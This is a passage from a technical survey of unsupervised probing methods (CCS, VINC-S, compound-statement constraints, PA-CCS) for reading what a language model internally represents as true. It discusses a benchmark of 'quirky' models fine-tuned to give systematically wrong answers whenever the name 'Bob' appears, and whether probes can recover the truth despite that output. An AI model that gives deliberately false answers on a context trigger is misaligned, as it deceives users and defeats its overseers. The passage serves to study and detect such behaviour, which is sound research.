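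The method starts with groups of paraphrases. Each group contains several wordings of one question, and each wording gives a contrast pair. Averaging the activations of the "Yes" texts in a group gives one centroid, and averaging the "No" texts gives another. VINC-S then looks for a direction w, of length 1, along which four quantities are large:

- **Variance (V):** how much the centroids' positions vary from question to question. This rewards confident scores, like the confidence term in CCS.
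- **Invariance (I):** minus the average variance of the positions within a group. It is at most zero, and it reaches zero when all the wordings of each text have the same position.
- **Negative covariance (N):** minus twice the covariance between the positions of the "Yes" and "No" centroids. This rewards negation consistency.
- **Supervision (S):** the variance between the average true statement and the average false statement, for researchers who have some labels they trust.

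Invariance is not enough on its own, because a direction along which all texts have the same position is invariant but doesn't distinguish between them. The variance term prevents this. If V and N have equal weights and the other terms have zero weight, VINC-S is the same as CRC-TPC applied to the centroids. This follows from the variance identity used earlier.

Each quantity can be written as wᵀ(matrix)w, where the matrix contains variances and covariances of the activations. The four can therefore be combined into one matrix M, with weights of zero or more:

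M = αV + βI + γN + δS

The best direction is the one that maximises wᵀMw. M is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, v₂ and so on, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and any direction w is a mixture c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …. Because w has length 1, the squares c₁² + c₂² + … add up to 1. Multiplying out gives

wᵀMw = λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …

This is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it cannot exceed the largest one, λ₁. It equals λ₁ when w is v₁, the dominant eigenvector. EleutherAI proved the same result by setting a derivative to zero, which gives the eigenvector equation Mw = λw. A computer can find v₁ directly, without random starting points. EleutherAI used labelled examples to decide which end of the direction means "true".

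Before this calculation, EleutherAI used a method called LEACE to erase information from the activations about whether a text is the "Yes" or the "No" half of its pair and which paraphrase it uses. A linear classifier can detect a label only if the average activations differ between the classes. LEACE removes those differences while changing the activations as little as possible. A pattern that varies from question to question within each template may not create such differences, so LEACE can leave it in place.

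### What invariance penalises

The order in which a question lists its options is one such pattern. Take the questions "Are whales mammals or fish?" and "Are whales fish or mammals?", each followed by the answer "Mammals". Suppose the model has three features: one for truth, one for whether the answer is the option listed first, and one for what a character called Alice believes. Alice thinks whales are fish. With invented scores, the three features compare as follows:

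| Feature | First wording | Second wording | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.0025 |
| Answer listed first (template feature) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Alice's belief (persona feature) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For truth it is 0.05² = 0.0025, and for the template feature it is 0.4² = 0.16, so the invariance penalty is 64 times as large for the template feature as for truth. The penalty is zero for Alice's belief, so her wrong answer scores slightly better than the right one.

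The other terms do not necessarily correct this. Suppose that over many questions the three features vary independently, and that the two halves of each pair always lie on opposite sides of zero. With weights of 1 on the first three terms and no supervision, VINC-S ranks them like this:

| Direction | Positions of one half in the two wordings | V | I | N | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1.1 and 0.9, or −1.1 and −0.9 | 2 | −0.02 | 2 | 3.98 |
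| Answer listed first | 1.5 and −1.5, in either order | 0 | −4.5 | 0 | −4.5 |
| Alice's belief | 1 and 1, or −1 and −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

PCA on the individual texts would select the order of the options, because its variance in the differences is 9, compared with 4.04 for truth and 4 for Alice's belief. VINC-S strongly rejects option order but selects Alice's belief over truth by 0.02. Raising the weight on invariance widens this margin. The example also shows why the dominant eigenvector must be the one with the most positive eigenvalue, because the eigenvalue furthest from zero is −4.5 and belongs to the template feature.

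The template feature also has no variance between centroids, because its two positions cancel when VINC-S averages the wordings. Averaging would therefore have excluded it even without the invariance term.

Both the averaging and the penalty work only if the distracting pattern varies within a group. If a researcher rewrites a film review's prompt in ten ways but leaves "Banana" at the end of each, a feature that detects "Banana" has the same value on all ten, so neither method rules it out. Rewording also can't vary a distractor that is part of a text's meaning. For example, Schouten and Bloem found that probes on COPA followed the pleasantness of an outcome, and "His guests went hungry" is unpleasant in any wording.

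Paraphrase invariance can therefore exclude the patterns that the researcher thought to vary or that happen to vary between templates. In this respect it is weaker than cluster normalisation, which can find a pattern like "Banana" even if no one knew about it beforehand. But unlike paraphrase invariance, cluster normalisation needs the pattern to form distinct clusters.

### A benchmark with models that make deliberate errors

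In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues compared probing methods on models whose output is known to be wrong. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make errors that follow simple rules when "Bob" does. On addition problems, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he says that 22 + 59 is 91. On geography questions, he takes the most populous city in a region to be its capital. They made 12 datasets of this kind and fine-tuned eight base models on each (Pythia models from 410M to 12B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B), which gave 96 "quirky" models.

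The main test imitates a case in which people can check only easy questions. Mallen and colleagues trained each probe on the easiest quarter of the questions in prompts with Alice, then tested it on the hardest quarter in prompts with Bob. The probe passes if it continues to report the correct answer where the model's output is wrong. They measured how much of the gap it closed between two reference points. The lower one, an average AUROC of 0.53, came from probes trained on Bob's answers in prompts with Bob, and the upper one, 0.87, from probes trained on the correct answers in prompts with Alice. A value of 1 means that the probe closed the whole gap:

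| Probe on contrast pairs | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, with labels | 0.75 | – |
| Difference-in-means, with labels | 0.72 | – |
| CCS | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| CRC-TPC | 0.54 | 0.36 |

Difference-in-means takes the direction from the average false example to the average true one. The best probe, logistic regression on contrast pairs, reached an AUROC of 0.79. CCS and CRC-TPC were less accurate, though they rarely switched to Bob's answers when the context changed. They became much worse when trained on questions from both characters and of every difficulty, using labels only to decide which end of the direction meant "true". Researchers would want to use an unsupervised method this way, and Mallen and colleagues concluded that the two methods gained nothing directly from being unsupervised.

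Varied wording caused even more trouble. In a further experiment on Mistral-7B, Mallen and colleagues assigned each question one of at least ten templates at random, in different styles and with different sentence structures. They also tried varied templates inside a standard frame that always ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct. The shares of the gap that probes trained on Alice's easy questions closed were:

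| Probe on contrast pairs | One template | Varied templates | Varied templates in a standard frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, with labels | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| CCS | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.52 |
| CRC-TPC | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

With varied templates, CCS and CRC-TPC did no better, or barely better, than the lower reference point, while logistic regression's performance barely dropped. The models still had the information, since the upper reference point fell only from 0.95 to 0.93. CCS and CRC-TPC probably did poorly because differences between templates became more salient than truth. Each question appeared in only one template, so neither method could check whether its answers stayed the same across wordings, a check that VINC-S adds.

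### VINC-S on the quirky models

EleutherAI trained VINC-S on prompts with Alice and tested it on harder questions with Bob, trying many combinations of the four weights. With the standard frame, and averaged over all layers, the results were:

| Method | AUROC on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|
| Best VINC-S settings | 0.648 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.63 |
| CRC-TPC | 0.611 |

These figures are lower than the 0.79 above partly because they include layers that carry little information about the answer. At a well-chosen layer, almost any combination of weights worked as long as it included variance.

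The gain over difference-in-means is under 0.02, and it can't be credited to invariance alone. The settings that included variance and excluded negation consistency all did best, whatever weight they gave to invariance. EleutherAI concluded that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful". Averaged over layers, negation consistency hurt performance, though including variance reduced the harm. Schouten and Bloem later found the opposite on ordinary datasets, where dropping variance and keeping the covariance between the two halves made a failing probe work. The two tests measure different things, since EleutherAI's probes had to transfer to a new character and harder questions.

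The comparison may also understate what paraphrases contribute. EleutherAI treated both baselines as special cases of VINC-S, so the baselines also used centroids, and it averaged every probe's scores over paraphrases in the evaluation. As the whale example shows, averaging can remove a template feature before the invariance term has any effect. The results therefore provide little evidence about how a probe that uses several paraphrases compares with one that uses none.

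EleutherAI called the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful" and said it had failed to show that any method generalised predictably better. It also noted a mismatch between the benchmark and contrast pairs. Fine-tuning taught the quirky models to predict an answer from the end of a prompt, but contrast-pair methods append the answer and read the activations there, at a position the fine-tuning did not cover. The probes therefore depend on the fine-tuned behaviour generalising to that position. Mallen and colleagues shared this concern, though they still got clearly positive results with contrast pairs. They considered the mismatch a weakness both of their benchmark and of methods that need contrast pairs.

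Despite these results, the unsupervised version is still in use. Laurito, Belrose and colleagues (2025) made it the default method in *CCS-Lib*, their software package for unsupervised probing, but did not report new tests of it.

### Training the model itself to be consistent

A researcher can also fine-tune the whole model to give the same answer to every wording of a question. *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2022) describes a way to do this without labels, using a loss that penalises the model when its predictions for one example differ between two templates. As with probes, the model can satisfy this loss trivially by giving every input the same answer. To make this less likely, the method holds one of the two predictions fixed at each step and adjusts only the other.

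*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) proposes a majority vote instead. The model answers each question in several templates, and if more than half of the answers agree, training uses that answer as the label. If three of five templates produce "yes", the model is trained to answer "yes" in all five. This can correct an error that appears in only a few wordings, but it would also spread a misconception that appears in most wordings to the rest.

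The most direct evidence against requiring invariance comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They fine-tuned strong models from the GPT-4 family on labels from weaker models and tried to make the strong models more accurate than the labels. In one attempt, they had the strong model rephrase each input and added a loss that encouraged it to give both versions the same answer. They found no improvement on the language datasets they selected.

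This is a short negative result from preliminary experiments, and the team noted that it had not tuned its methods optimally. It also concerns fine-tuning on imperfect labels, not training a probe without labels. But it could plausibly carry over to probes. If the weak model's errors come from misunderstanding the task, it will mostly repeat them when the prompt is reworded. A strong model that imitates those errors could then be as consistent as one that answers correctly.

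EleutherAI accepted the result as some evidence that paraphrase invariance would not be useful in general, but still recommended trying again with more capable models. Invariance is expected to help because a logically consistent person gives about the same credence to statements with the same meaning, and this reasoning is more likely to hold for more capable models. A small model may represent a fact well in one wording and badly in another, so that invariance penalises its knowledge along with the distractors. A stronger model should vary less in this way, so invariance would penalise its knowledge less, but its representations of characters would probably be more consistent too.

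### Templates that invoke different characters

Requiring the same answer across ordinary paraphrases does not penalise a persona feature, because the paraphrases do not change the character. A researcher could change the character deliberately, by putting each question to Professor Smith in one template and to a believer in folk tales in another, and require the same score from both. A feature that tracks the opinion of whichever character is in the prompt might score 0.9 and 0.1, and the constraint would penalise it as heavily as the template feature in the whale example. But a feature that tracks the folk-tale believer's opinion in both templates could score 0.2 each time and avoid any penalty.

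Such templates must also contain the same question. One of the quirky datasets has questions about whether Bob thinks that a certain city is a capital. If Bob is wrong, "yes" can be the correct answer even though the city is not a capital. Requiring the same score for Alice and Bob would then penalise a probe for correctly tracking the answer to the question. The question in each template must be about the world, with the character used only as a speaker or as background.

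With suitable templates, the outcome depends on how the model stores its characters' opinions. Mallen and colleagues set out three hypotheses before their experiments, and each has a different consequence for invariance:

| Hypothesis | What the activations contain in every context | Result of demanding invariance across characters |
|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent knowledge | No character's answers, since each set appears only when that character is present | No suitable feature remains |
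| Context-independent knowledge | Every character's answers | All of them remain |
| "Chameleon" | The truth, or the answers of one or a few typical characters | Whatever is shared across contexts remains |

Requiring invariance helps most under the chameleon hypothesis, in which the model represents one central view and adjusts its output to suit the context. Even then, the central view might be that of a typical author of internet text, including that author's misconceptions.

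The quirky models seem closer to the second hypothesis. At well-chosen layers, probes trained on Alice's answers still predicted the correct answers when Bob was in the prompt. Probes trained on Bob's answers also worked on prompts with Alice, without simply following the model's output. If both sets of answers are readable in both contexts, requiring invariance cannot distinguish them. Mallen and colleagues warn that this may not apply to ordinary models, which have far more characters to represent. They consider it implausible that a base model represents, in most contexts, what Jennifer Aniston knows. Requiring the same answer across templates with different speakers might therefore rule out a minor character's answers.

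Prompting a model to speak as someone else should do little damage to a truth feature. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that prompting a model to play historical figures hardly changed the scores of probes trained to separate true statements from false ones. Training the model more deeply in a character did shift the scores, most clearly in the larger model, and so did fine-tuning that caused broad misbehaviour. Requiring the same answer across characters is therefore safer when the character comes from a prompt than when it comes from training.

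Varying the context has worked well where researchers also had labels. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that a probe fitted only in contexts where the model complies cannot distinguish the truth from the answer that the context prescribes. A probe fitted across mixed contexts, with labelled examples in which the candidate answers differ, recovered the truth with an AUROC of 1.000 in the final layer of the main model. The second probe also had more training data, and the two have not yet been compared with equal amounts. Its labels identified which of the rival answers was true, but invariance cannot distinguish between two characters whose opinions both stay the same in every template.

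## Requiring logical consistency across compound and related statements

Paraphrase invariance compares different wordings of one statement, but logic also connects different statements. Anyone who thinks that whales are fish and that bats are birds should also accept "Whales are fish and bats are birds". Requiring a probe's outputs to follow these connections should exclude features like "Banana", but not a character's false beliefs if they are consistent with each other. Researchers proposed such constraints soon after CCS appeared, but no published work seems to have trained an unsupervised probe with them.

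### Four combinations that add up to one

The proposal comes from Hänni, Laurito and colleagues, in *Possible ways to expand on "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision"*, an online post asking for feedback on research ideas. Take any two statements P and Q, such as "2 + 2 = 4" and "Cats are mammals". Exactly one of four combinations is true: P and Q, P and not-Q, not-P and Q, or not-P and not-Q. Their probabilities must therefore add up to one, and the loss can penalise any deviation:

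penalty = [p(P and Q) + p(P and not-Q) + p(not-P and Q) + p(not-P and not-Q) − 1]²

Hänni and colleagues aimed to replace the confidence term of the CCS loss, which pushes scores towards 0 or 1 although no law of probability requires this. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, give the example of a probe that scores a statement 0.6 and its negation 0.4. The probe can reduce its loss by changing these scores to 0.99 and 0.01, whatever probabilities the model assigns. CCS can therefore show at best which statements a model accepts, not the probabilities it assigns to them. Hänni and colleagues wanted a probe that could also handle uncertain statements like "My next coin toss will land heads".

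Without the confidence term, a probe that answers 0.5 to everything satisfies negation consistency. It fails the new test, because four scores of 0.5 add up to 2 and the penalty is 1. But a probe can still pass by giving 0.5 to every simple statement and 0.25 to every combination. Hänni and colleagues also suggested a stronger condition:

p(P) = p(P and Q) + p(P and not-Q)

The constraints would also require the probability of not-P to equal the sum of the probabilities of "not-P and Q" and "not-P and not-Q". The uninformative probe passes this too, because it assigns 0.5 to each simple statement and 0.25 to each combination. Adding more laws of probability cannot rule it out, because these are the correct probabilities for two independent tosses of a fair coin. The probe only has to detect whether a sentence is a combination to produce them.

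Normalising simple statements and combinations separately, as CCS does with "Yes" and "No" texts, would hide that difference from a linear probe, but Hänni and colleagues were unsure whether normalisation makes sense for plain statements. Without normalisation, the method still needs a confidence term or a few labels. One commenter on the post first doubted that compound statements could replace the confidence term, then decided the idea had a reasonable chance of working. The commenter worried more that the open models of the time might handle "and" and "or" too badly for a linear probe to be accurate on compound statements.

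### Searching for a concept by its shape

Hänni developed the idea into a general framework in *Searching for a model's concepts by their shape* (2023). A researcher lists related concepts, writes down the relations they satisfy, and searches the model for features that satisfy the same relations. This method requires no labels.

The framework resembles Ramsification, a philosophical method for giving meaning to a theory's new terms. Suppose a theory says that electrons have charge, that things with charge tickle you, and that electrons cause lightning. Ramsification assigns "electron" and "charge" whatever meanings make these sentences as true as possible. But some very contrived meanings will probably fit as well. Hänni suggests considering only features that a trained model has learned, since those are more likely to be natural concepts.

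CCS fits this description, with negation as the main relation, and the framework extends the search to any rule of inference. For example, modus ponens derives Q from P and "if P then Q". So P, "if P then Q" and not-Q cannot all be true, and a loss could penalise the product of their three scores. The product is 0.729 if all three score 0.9, but falls to 0.081 if not-Q scores 0.1 instead.

Ordinary language makes such rules hard to apply. Hänni notes that "P and Q", "P implies Q" and "Q, supposing that P" can be difficult to tell apart in English, and a model may not interpret a sentence as the researcher intended. One way to avoid this is to use a restricted set of sentences, such as combinations of claims about the heights of famous buildings. Researchers also have to know the logical relations in advance. *VAL-Bench* (2025) points out that no established operators measure contradiction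 or consequence directly in a model's representations.

A deeper problem is that several features can satisfy the same consistency constraints. Hänni considers searching for a model's preferences by looking for a feature that obeys the standard axioms for choosing between gambles. Ranking gambles by the expected value of any quantity satisfies those axioms, so a feature that ranked them by expected rainfall would pass as easily as one that ranked them by what the model prefers. The same problem arises for truth, where it is possible to count the other features that the constraints don't rule out.

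### How many labellings logic removes

Two logically independent statements, P and Q, generate 2⁴ = 16 propositions, because a proposition can be true or false under each of the four combinations of truth values for P and Q. The 16 include P itself, "P or Q", "exactly one of P and Q", one proposition that is always true and one that is always false. They form 8 pairs, each containing a proposition and its negation. Negation consistency requires exactly one proposition in each pair to be true, but it can be either one, so it allows 2⁸ = 256 labellings. Full logical consistency allows only 4, because the truth values of P and Q determine all the others.

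The constraints remove 252 of the 256 labellings, but the 4 that remain include every possible way of labelling P and Q. With n independent statements, all 2ⁿ ways of labelling them remain. Farquhar and colleagues' theorem that any labelling can reach the lowest CCS loss therefore still applies to unrelated questions. Even a random labelling has no penalty if the probe labels the compound statements to match. Compound constraints can help rule out a wrong labelling only if no direction in the model's activations gives both that labelling and matching labels for the compound statements.

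Logical consistency rules out more labellings when the simple statements are related. For example, four statements could be that the Eiffel Tower is more than 400, 300, 200 and 100 metres tall. Each entails the next, so if one is true, all the later ones are too. Only 5 of the 2⁴ = 16 possible labellings are consistent, because the first true statement can be any of the four, or none of them is true. In general, a chain of n such statements reduces 2ⁿ labellings to n + 1, so ten statements leave 11 of 1,024.

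Each of these is a coherent assignment, meaning a set of truth values or probabilities that breaks no law of logic or probability. Only one of the five is correct, since the tower is 330 metres tall. Someone who thinks it is 250 metres tall will get one of the four questions wrong without contradicting themselves.

### Random words and coherent characters

The difference between distractor features and persona features shows up in a small example. Let P be "Whales are fish" and Q be "Bats are birds". Both are false, but a character called Alice believes both. Suppose also that a researcher appends "Banana" or "Shed" to each sentence at random, and that a probe answers "true" after "Banana". With one invented draw of the words, the scores are:

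| Statement | Truth | Alice's belief | Appended word |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| P and Q | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| P and not-Q | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not-P and Q | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| not-P and not-Q | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the four combinations | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Penalty | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Once P and Q have labels, only one of the 16 ways to label their four combinations is coherent. Random labels match it one time in 16, and the chance that they do so for ten separate pairs of statements is less than one in a trillion. The average penalty for random labels is 2, which is worse than the penalty of 1 for answering 0.5 to everything.

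The feature is still penalized when all four combinations end in the same word. If that word is "Banana", the scores add up to 4 and the penalty is 9. If it is "Shed", they add up to 0 and the penalty is 1. This is an advantage over paraphrase invariance, which cannot detect a word that stays the same in every version of a question.

Alice has no penalty, and adding more rules would not change this, because her beliefs could all be true together. Compound constraints can exclude some views that pass the negation test, but only incoherent ones. Suppose that of three people, one believes both P and Q, one believes only P, and one believes only Q. Most of them accept P and most accept Q, but most reject "P and Q". A feature that tracked majority opinion would pass the negation test on all three statements but fail the compound test, while a feature that tracked any one of the three people would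 pass both.

Levinstein and Herrmann reached much the same conclusion in 2023, arguing that even checking all the standard axioms of probability "will not come close to isolating truth". Their example of a probe that finds "true and commonly believed" instead of "true" is weaker than it looks. They note that the probabilities of that property and its opposite add up to one, but a probe that applied the property to both a statement and its negation would break negation consistency on little-known truths. It would score the statement low because few people believe it, and the negation low because it is false. Their other example, "believed by most people", can fail the compound test in the way just described. Their argument works best for a probe that finds the beliefs of a single coherent person.

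### When real knowledge breaks the rules

Logical constraints may also reject the feature that the researcher wants, because no system with limited computing power can be expected to be coherent across everything it represents. A model may know every premise of an argument without having worked out the conclusion. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, draws on a known result that checking whether probabilities for many related statements are coherent is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is efficient in every case, although checking small groups of statements is feasible.

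A person can know the rules of arithmetic and still be unable to say whether a particular 300-digit number is prime. If a model has the same sort of gap, its knowledge will incur a higher compound penalty. A character with only a few simple beliefs might have fewer gaps and so a smaller penalty. Small groups of statements with obvious connections are therefore safer to use, although they provide fewer constraints.

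Dragonevskiy argues that predicting text well can itself cause incoherence. Suppose half the writers in a training corpus assert P, half deny it, and the two groups write in different styles. The best predictor might give P a probability of 0.8 after text in one style and 0.2 after text in the other. Each figure is a good estimate of what writers in that group would say, but they cannot both be the probability that P is true. More data or a larger model would not remove the difference. A compound test that took the probability of P from one context and that of "P and Q" from the other could therefore find a contradiction, even if the probabilities were coherent within each context.

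### Truth directions under "not", "and" and "or"

A probe can satisfy compound constraints only if the model represents the truth of compound statements in roughly the same way as that of simple ones. The early evidence on this was discouraging even for negation. Levinstein and Herrmann trained small neural networks with labels to detect true statements from the activations of LLaMA 30b, then tested them on sentences containing "not". At the last layer, the accuracies were:

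| Test statements | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Without "not" | 0.826 | 0.722 |
| With "not", no such sentences in training | 0.408 | 0.555 |
| With "not", after training on the other topic's negations | 0.526 | 0.567 |

The training data for the bottom row also included the unnegated versions of the test topic's statements. The probes had apparently learned a feature that matched truth on unnegated statements but not on negated ones.

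CCS did no better on the same kind of sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". It reached a low loss but only 50% to 57% accuracy. At the last layer, its average score was 0.968 for sentences without "not" and 0.035 for sentences with it, so it had mostly learned to detect the negation. Normalisation was supposed to prevent this by subtracting averages, but these probes had a hidden layer, and a nonlinear probe can still detect the difference.

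Later work suggests that the model matters as much as the probe. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) plotted the activations of three LLaMA-2 models on simple true and false statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the false-to-true direction for statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations in early layers, roughly at right angles to it in middle layers, and aligned with it in later layers.

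They found a similar pattern for statements related by meaning rather than by "not". "Seventy is larger than sixty" and "Sixty is smaller than seventy" are equivalent, so a truth feature should score them alike. In the 13-billion-parameter model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions, so a probe fitted to one kind would tend to label the other backwards. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds separated along a common direction.

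Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models represent something like close association alongside truth. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", so association matches truth in ordinary sentences and conflicts with it in negated ones. The same conflict appears in the models' predictions, as when the largest model gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". Pure association gives a sentence and its negation the same score, so negation consistency should exclude it.

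Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested how far this depends on the model. They mention earlier work by Bürger and colleagues (2024), who found that the truth direction for affirmative statements was not aligned with a more general one and designed a special probe around the difference. Bao and colleagues trained ordinary probes with labels on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5:

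| Model | Topics on which probes succeeded |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, Llama-3.1-8B and their tuned versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

They conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently and that the special probe is then unnecessary. An AUROC above 0.5 is a low bar, since it only means doing better than chance. The trend still supports using logical constraints, because it suggests that stronger models are less likely to fail them for lack of ability.

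Bao and colleagues also trained probes on simple statements, both affirmative and negated, and tested them on statements joined by "and" or "or". On Llama-3.1-8B, all the probes succeeded on both, though they did better with "and" on three of the topics. This is good evidence that the probes transfer, but it does not show that the model's representations follow the rules for "and" and "or". A feature that simply averaged the truth of the two parts would also do well:

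| Simple statements | Average | Correct for "P and Q" | Correct for "P or Q" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One true | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Both false | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average of the two parts' scores treats "and" and "or" identically, yet it would have a perfect AUROC of 1 on both, because it ranks every true statement of each type above every false one. It would fail the test of Hänni and colleagues, because when P is true and Q is false, its scores for the four combinations are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0.5, which add up to 2.

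If a model's activations contained only this average, a compound penalty would reject a direction that classifies every simple statement correctly. AUROC results cannot rule out this possibility, because they measure only the ranking within each set of statements. To test it, researchers would need to compare a probe's score for "P and Q" with its scores for P, for Q and for the other three combinations.

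### Training a model to give coherent probabilities

Recent work has trained models to give coherent outputs, which gives some idea of how training for coherence might affect a probe. Dragonevskiy measures incoherence using Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss for whoever accepts them. Suppose a model gives P a probability of 0.7 and not-P a probability of 0.5, and accepts bets at those prices. A trader sells it one ticket that pays 1 if P is true and another that pays 1 if P is false. The trader collects 1.2 and pays out exactly 1, for a certain profit of 0.2. Spread over the two bets, this is 0.1 per unit staked, so the measure for a negation pair is |p(P) + p(not-P) − 1|/2.

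Dragonevskiy first tested four small open models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on negation, paraphrase, conjunction and transitivity. Median incoherence was below 0.025 for every model, but this was partly misleading because Qwen2.5-7B gave almost all its answers with near-total confidence, and a confident model can pass some tests without tracking truth. For example, labeling P, Q and "P and Q" all false is consistent even if P and Q are true. A model that labeled every statement false would fail the four-combination test, because the four probabilities would sum to 0 instead of 1.

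Dragonevskiy then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on facts with known answers and added a penalty equal to the profit of the best available trader. The trader could bet on negations and on the same statement in two question formats. Median incoherence on new negation pairs fell to 0.003, compared with 0.331 for models trained on the facts alone. But in two of the four runs, the model became coherent while losing accuracy, and it did no better than chance on questions that required chaining facts together. In these collapsed runs, probabilities either all settled at 0.5 or became extreme and mutually consistent without matching the facts.

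Adding a further penalty for inaccurate probabilities on statements with known answers let eight of ten runs avoid collapse. Negation incoherence fell to 0.0015, and accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% without the coherence training. Coherence also improved on transitivity, which the trader had never bet on. The extra penalty alone reduced negation incoherence from 0.282 to 0.118, so the trader accounts for only part of the improvement.

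An unsupervised probe would have no known answers to prevent either kind of collapse. The comparison is imperfect because fine-tuning can create new behaviour, while probing can only select among directions that already exist in the model. But both forms of collapse, an uninformative assignment and a coherent false one, follow from the logic of the constraints. Dragonevskiy explicitly accepts the second limitation, noting that no logical bet can make money from a coherent flat-earther. The method's only source of knowledge is the set of statements with known answers.

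Other recent studies use probes to examine coherence but train them with labels. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) trains models to imitate an ideal Bayesian assistant, then uses probes to read their prior and updated beliefs from the activations. It reports that these beliefs are consistent with Bayes' rule. It trains the probes on the ideal assistant's values, so it uses Bayes' rule only to check the beliefs after the probes have extracted them.

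*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses probes with three classes: true, false and neither. It counts a statement as one of the model's beliefs if the probe classifies it as true, even if the statement is false. All the constraints so far lack the third class, because they assume that every statement is either true or false. If "Chocolate is tasty" is neither, a probe could reasonably give low scores to both the statement and its negation, and negation consistency would wrongly penalise the probe.

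### Polarity-Aware CCS

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) presents Polarity-Aware CCS (PA-CCS), the closest work to the original proposal. PA-CCS pairs a harmful statement, such as a claim that a group is inferior, with a safe statement that contradicts it. Each statement appears once with "Yes" and once with "No", which gives four texts. A consistent probe should score the safe statement with "Yes" about the same as the harmful one with "No", and vice versa.

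Despite its name, PA-CCS does not add this requirement to the training. The probe learns from the ordinary CCS loss, and two measures then test how consistent it is. Write s⁺ and s⁻ for the probe's scores on the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and h⁺ and h⁻ for its scores on the harmful one. Polar Consistency has the size

½[(s⁺ − h⁻)² + (s⁻ − h⁺)²]

and becomes negative if the two endings disagree about which statement is preferable. The Contradiction Index is

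s⁺h⁺ + s⁻h⁻

which is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. Small positive values of Polar Consistency and low values of the Contradiction Index are good. The second measure is necessary because a probe that answers 0.5 to everything has a Polar Consistency of 0, but its Contradiction Index is 0.5.

Sadiekh and colleagues applied the measures to 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, at layers where the probe separated safe from harmful statements reasonably well, this changed Polar Consistency by 0.274 and the Contradiction Index by 0.322 on average. Switching between direct negations and a mixed set that included freely worded opposites changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. The probes therefore seem to respond to the meaning of "not", at least in those layers, which is more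 encouraging than Levinstein and Herrmann's 2023 results.

The measures cannot distinguish between opposite sets of beliefs, as two of the paper's own illustrative cases show:

| Statement the probe accepts | s⁺ | s⁻ | h⁺ | h⁻ | Polar Consistency | Contradiction Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Harmful | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |

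A probe that tracked the beliefs of a consistent bigot would do almost as well as one that tracked the beliefs of the bigot's opponent. A probe might also separate safe statements from harmful ones by whether they are socially acceptable to say, which would give consistent answers on these pairs without tracking whether the statements are true.

### The missing experiment

None of this work trains an unsupervised probe on compound statements, and apparently no other published work does either. Hänni wrote in 2023 that the team had not yet run any of the experiments the framework suggested. Bao and colleagues used labels, Dragonevskiy trained the model's outputs, and Sadiekh and colleagues checked consistency only after training. Internal Coherence Maximization, which labels a set of examples, applies some simple logical rules to the labels but does not train a probe.

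The first step would be to test whether a model's truth direction satisfies the four-combination rule. A probe trained on labeled simple statements would be enough. If the direction violated the rule badly, adding the rule to an unsupervised probe's loss would push that probe away from the model's knowledge.

If the direction did obey the rule, the next step would be to test whether the rule helps to find it. A commenter on the original proposal advised against looking for small gains on data where CCS already works. Data on which CCS fails but a probe trained with labels succeeds is more informative, because the model then clearly has the information and the weakness must lie in the unsupervised method. Film reviews with "Banana" or "Shed" added at the end meet this condition. The researcher would only need to write compound versions of the questions, such as whether the first of two reviews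 is positive and the second negative.

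## Choosing labels that predict one another

Logical constraints cover only the connections that a researcher has written down, but a language model can connect claims that no such rule links. If a prompt shows that someone marked "Whales are fish" as false, the model will predict that the same person would mark "Bats are birds" as false, although neither answer follows from the other. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) used such predictions in a labelling method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM).

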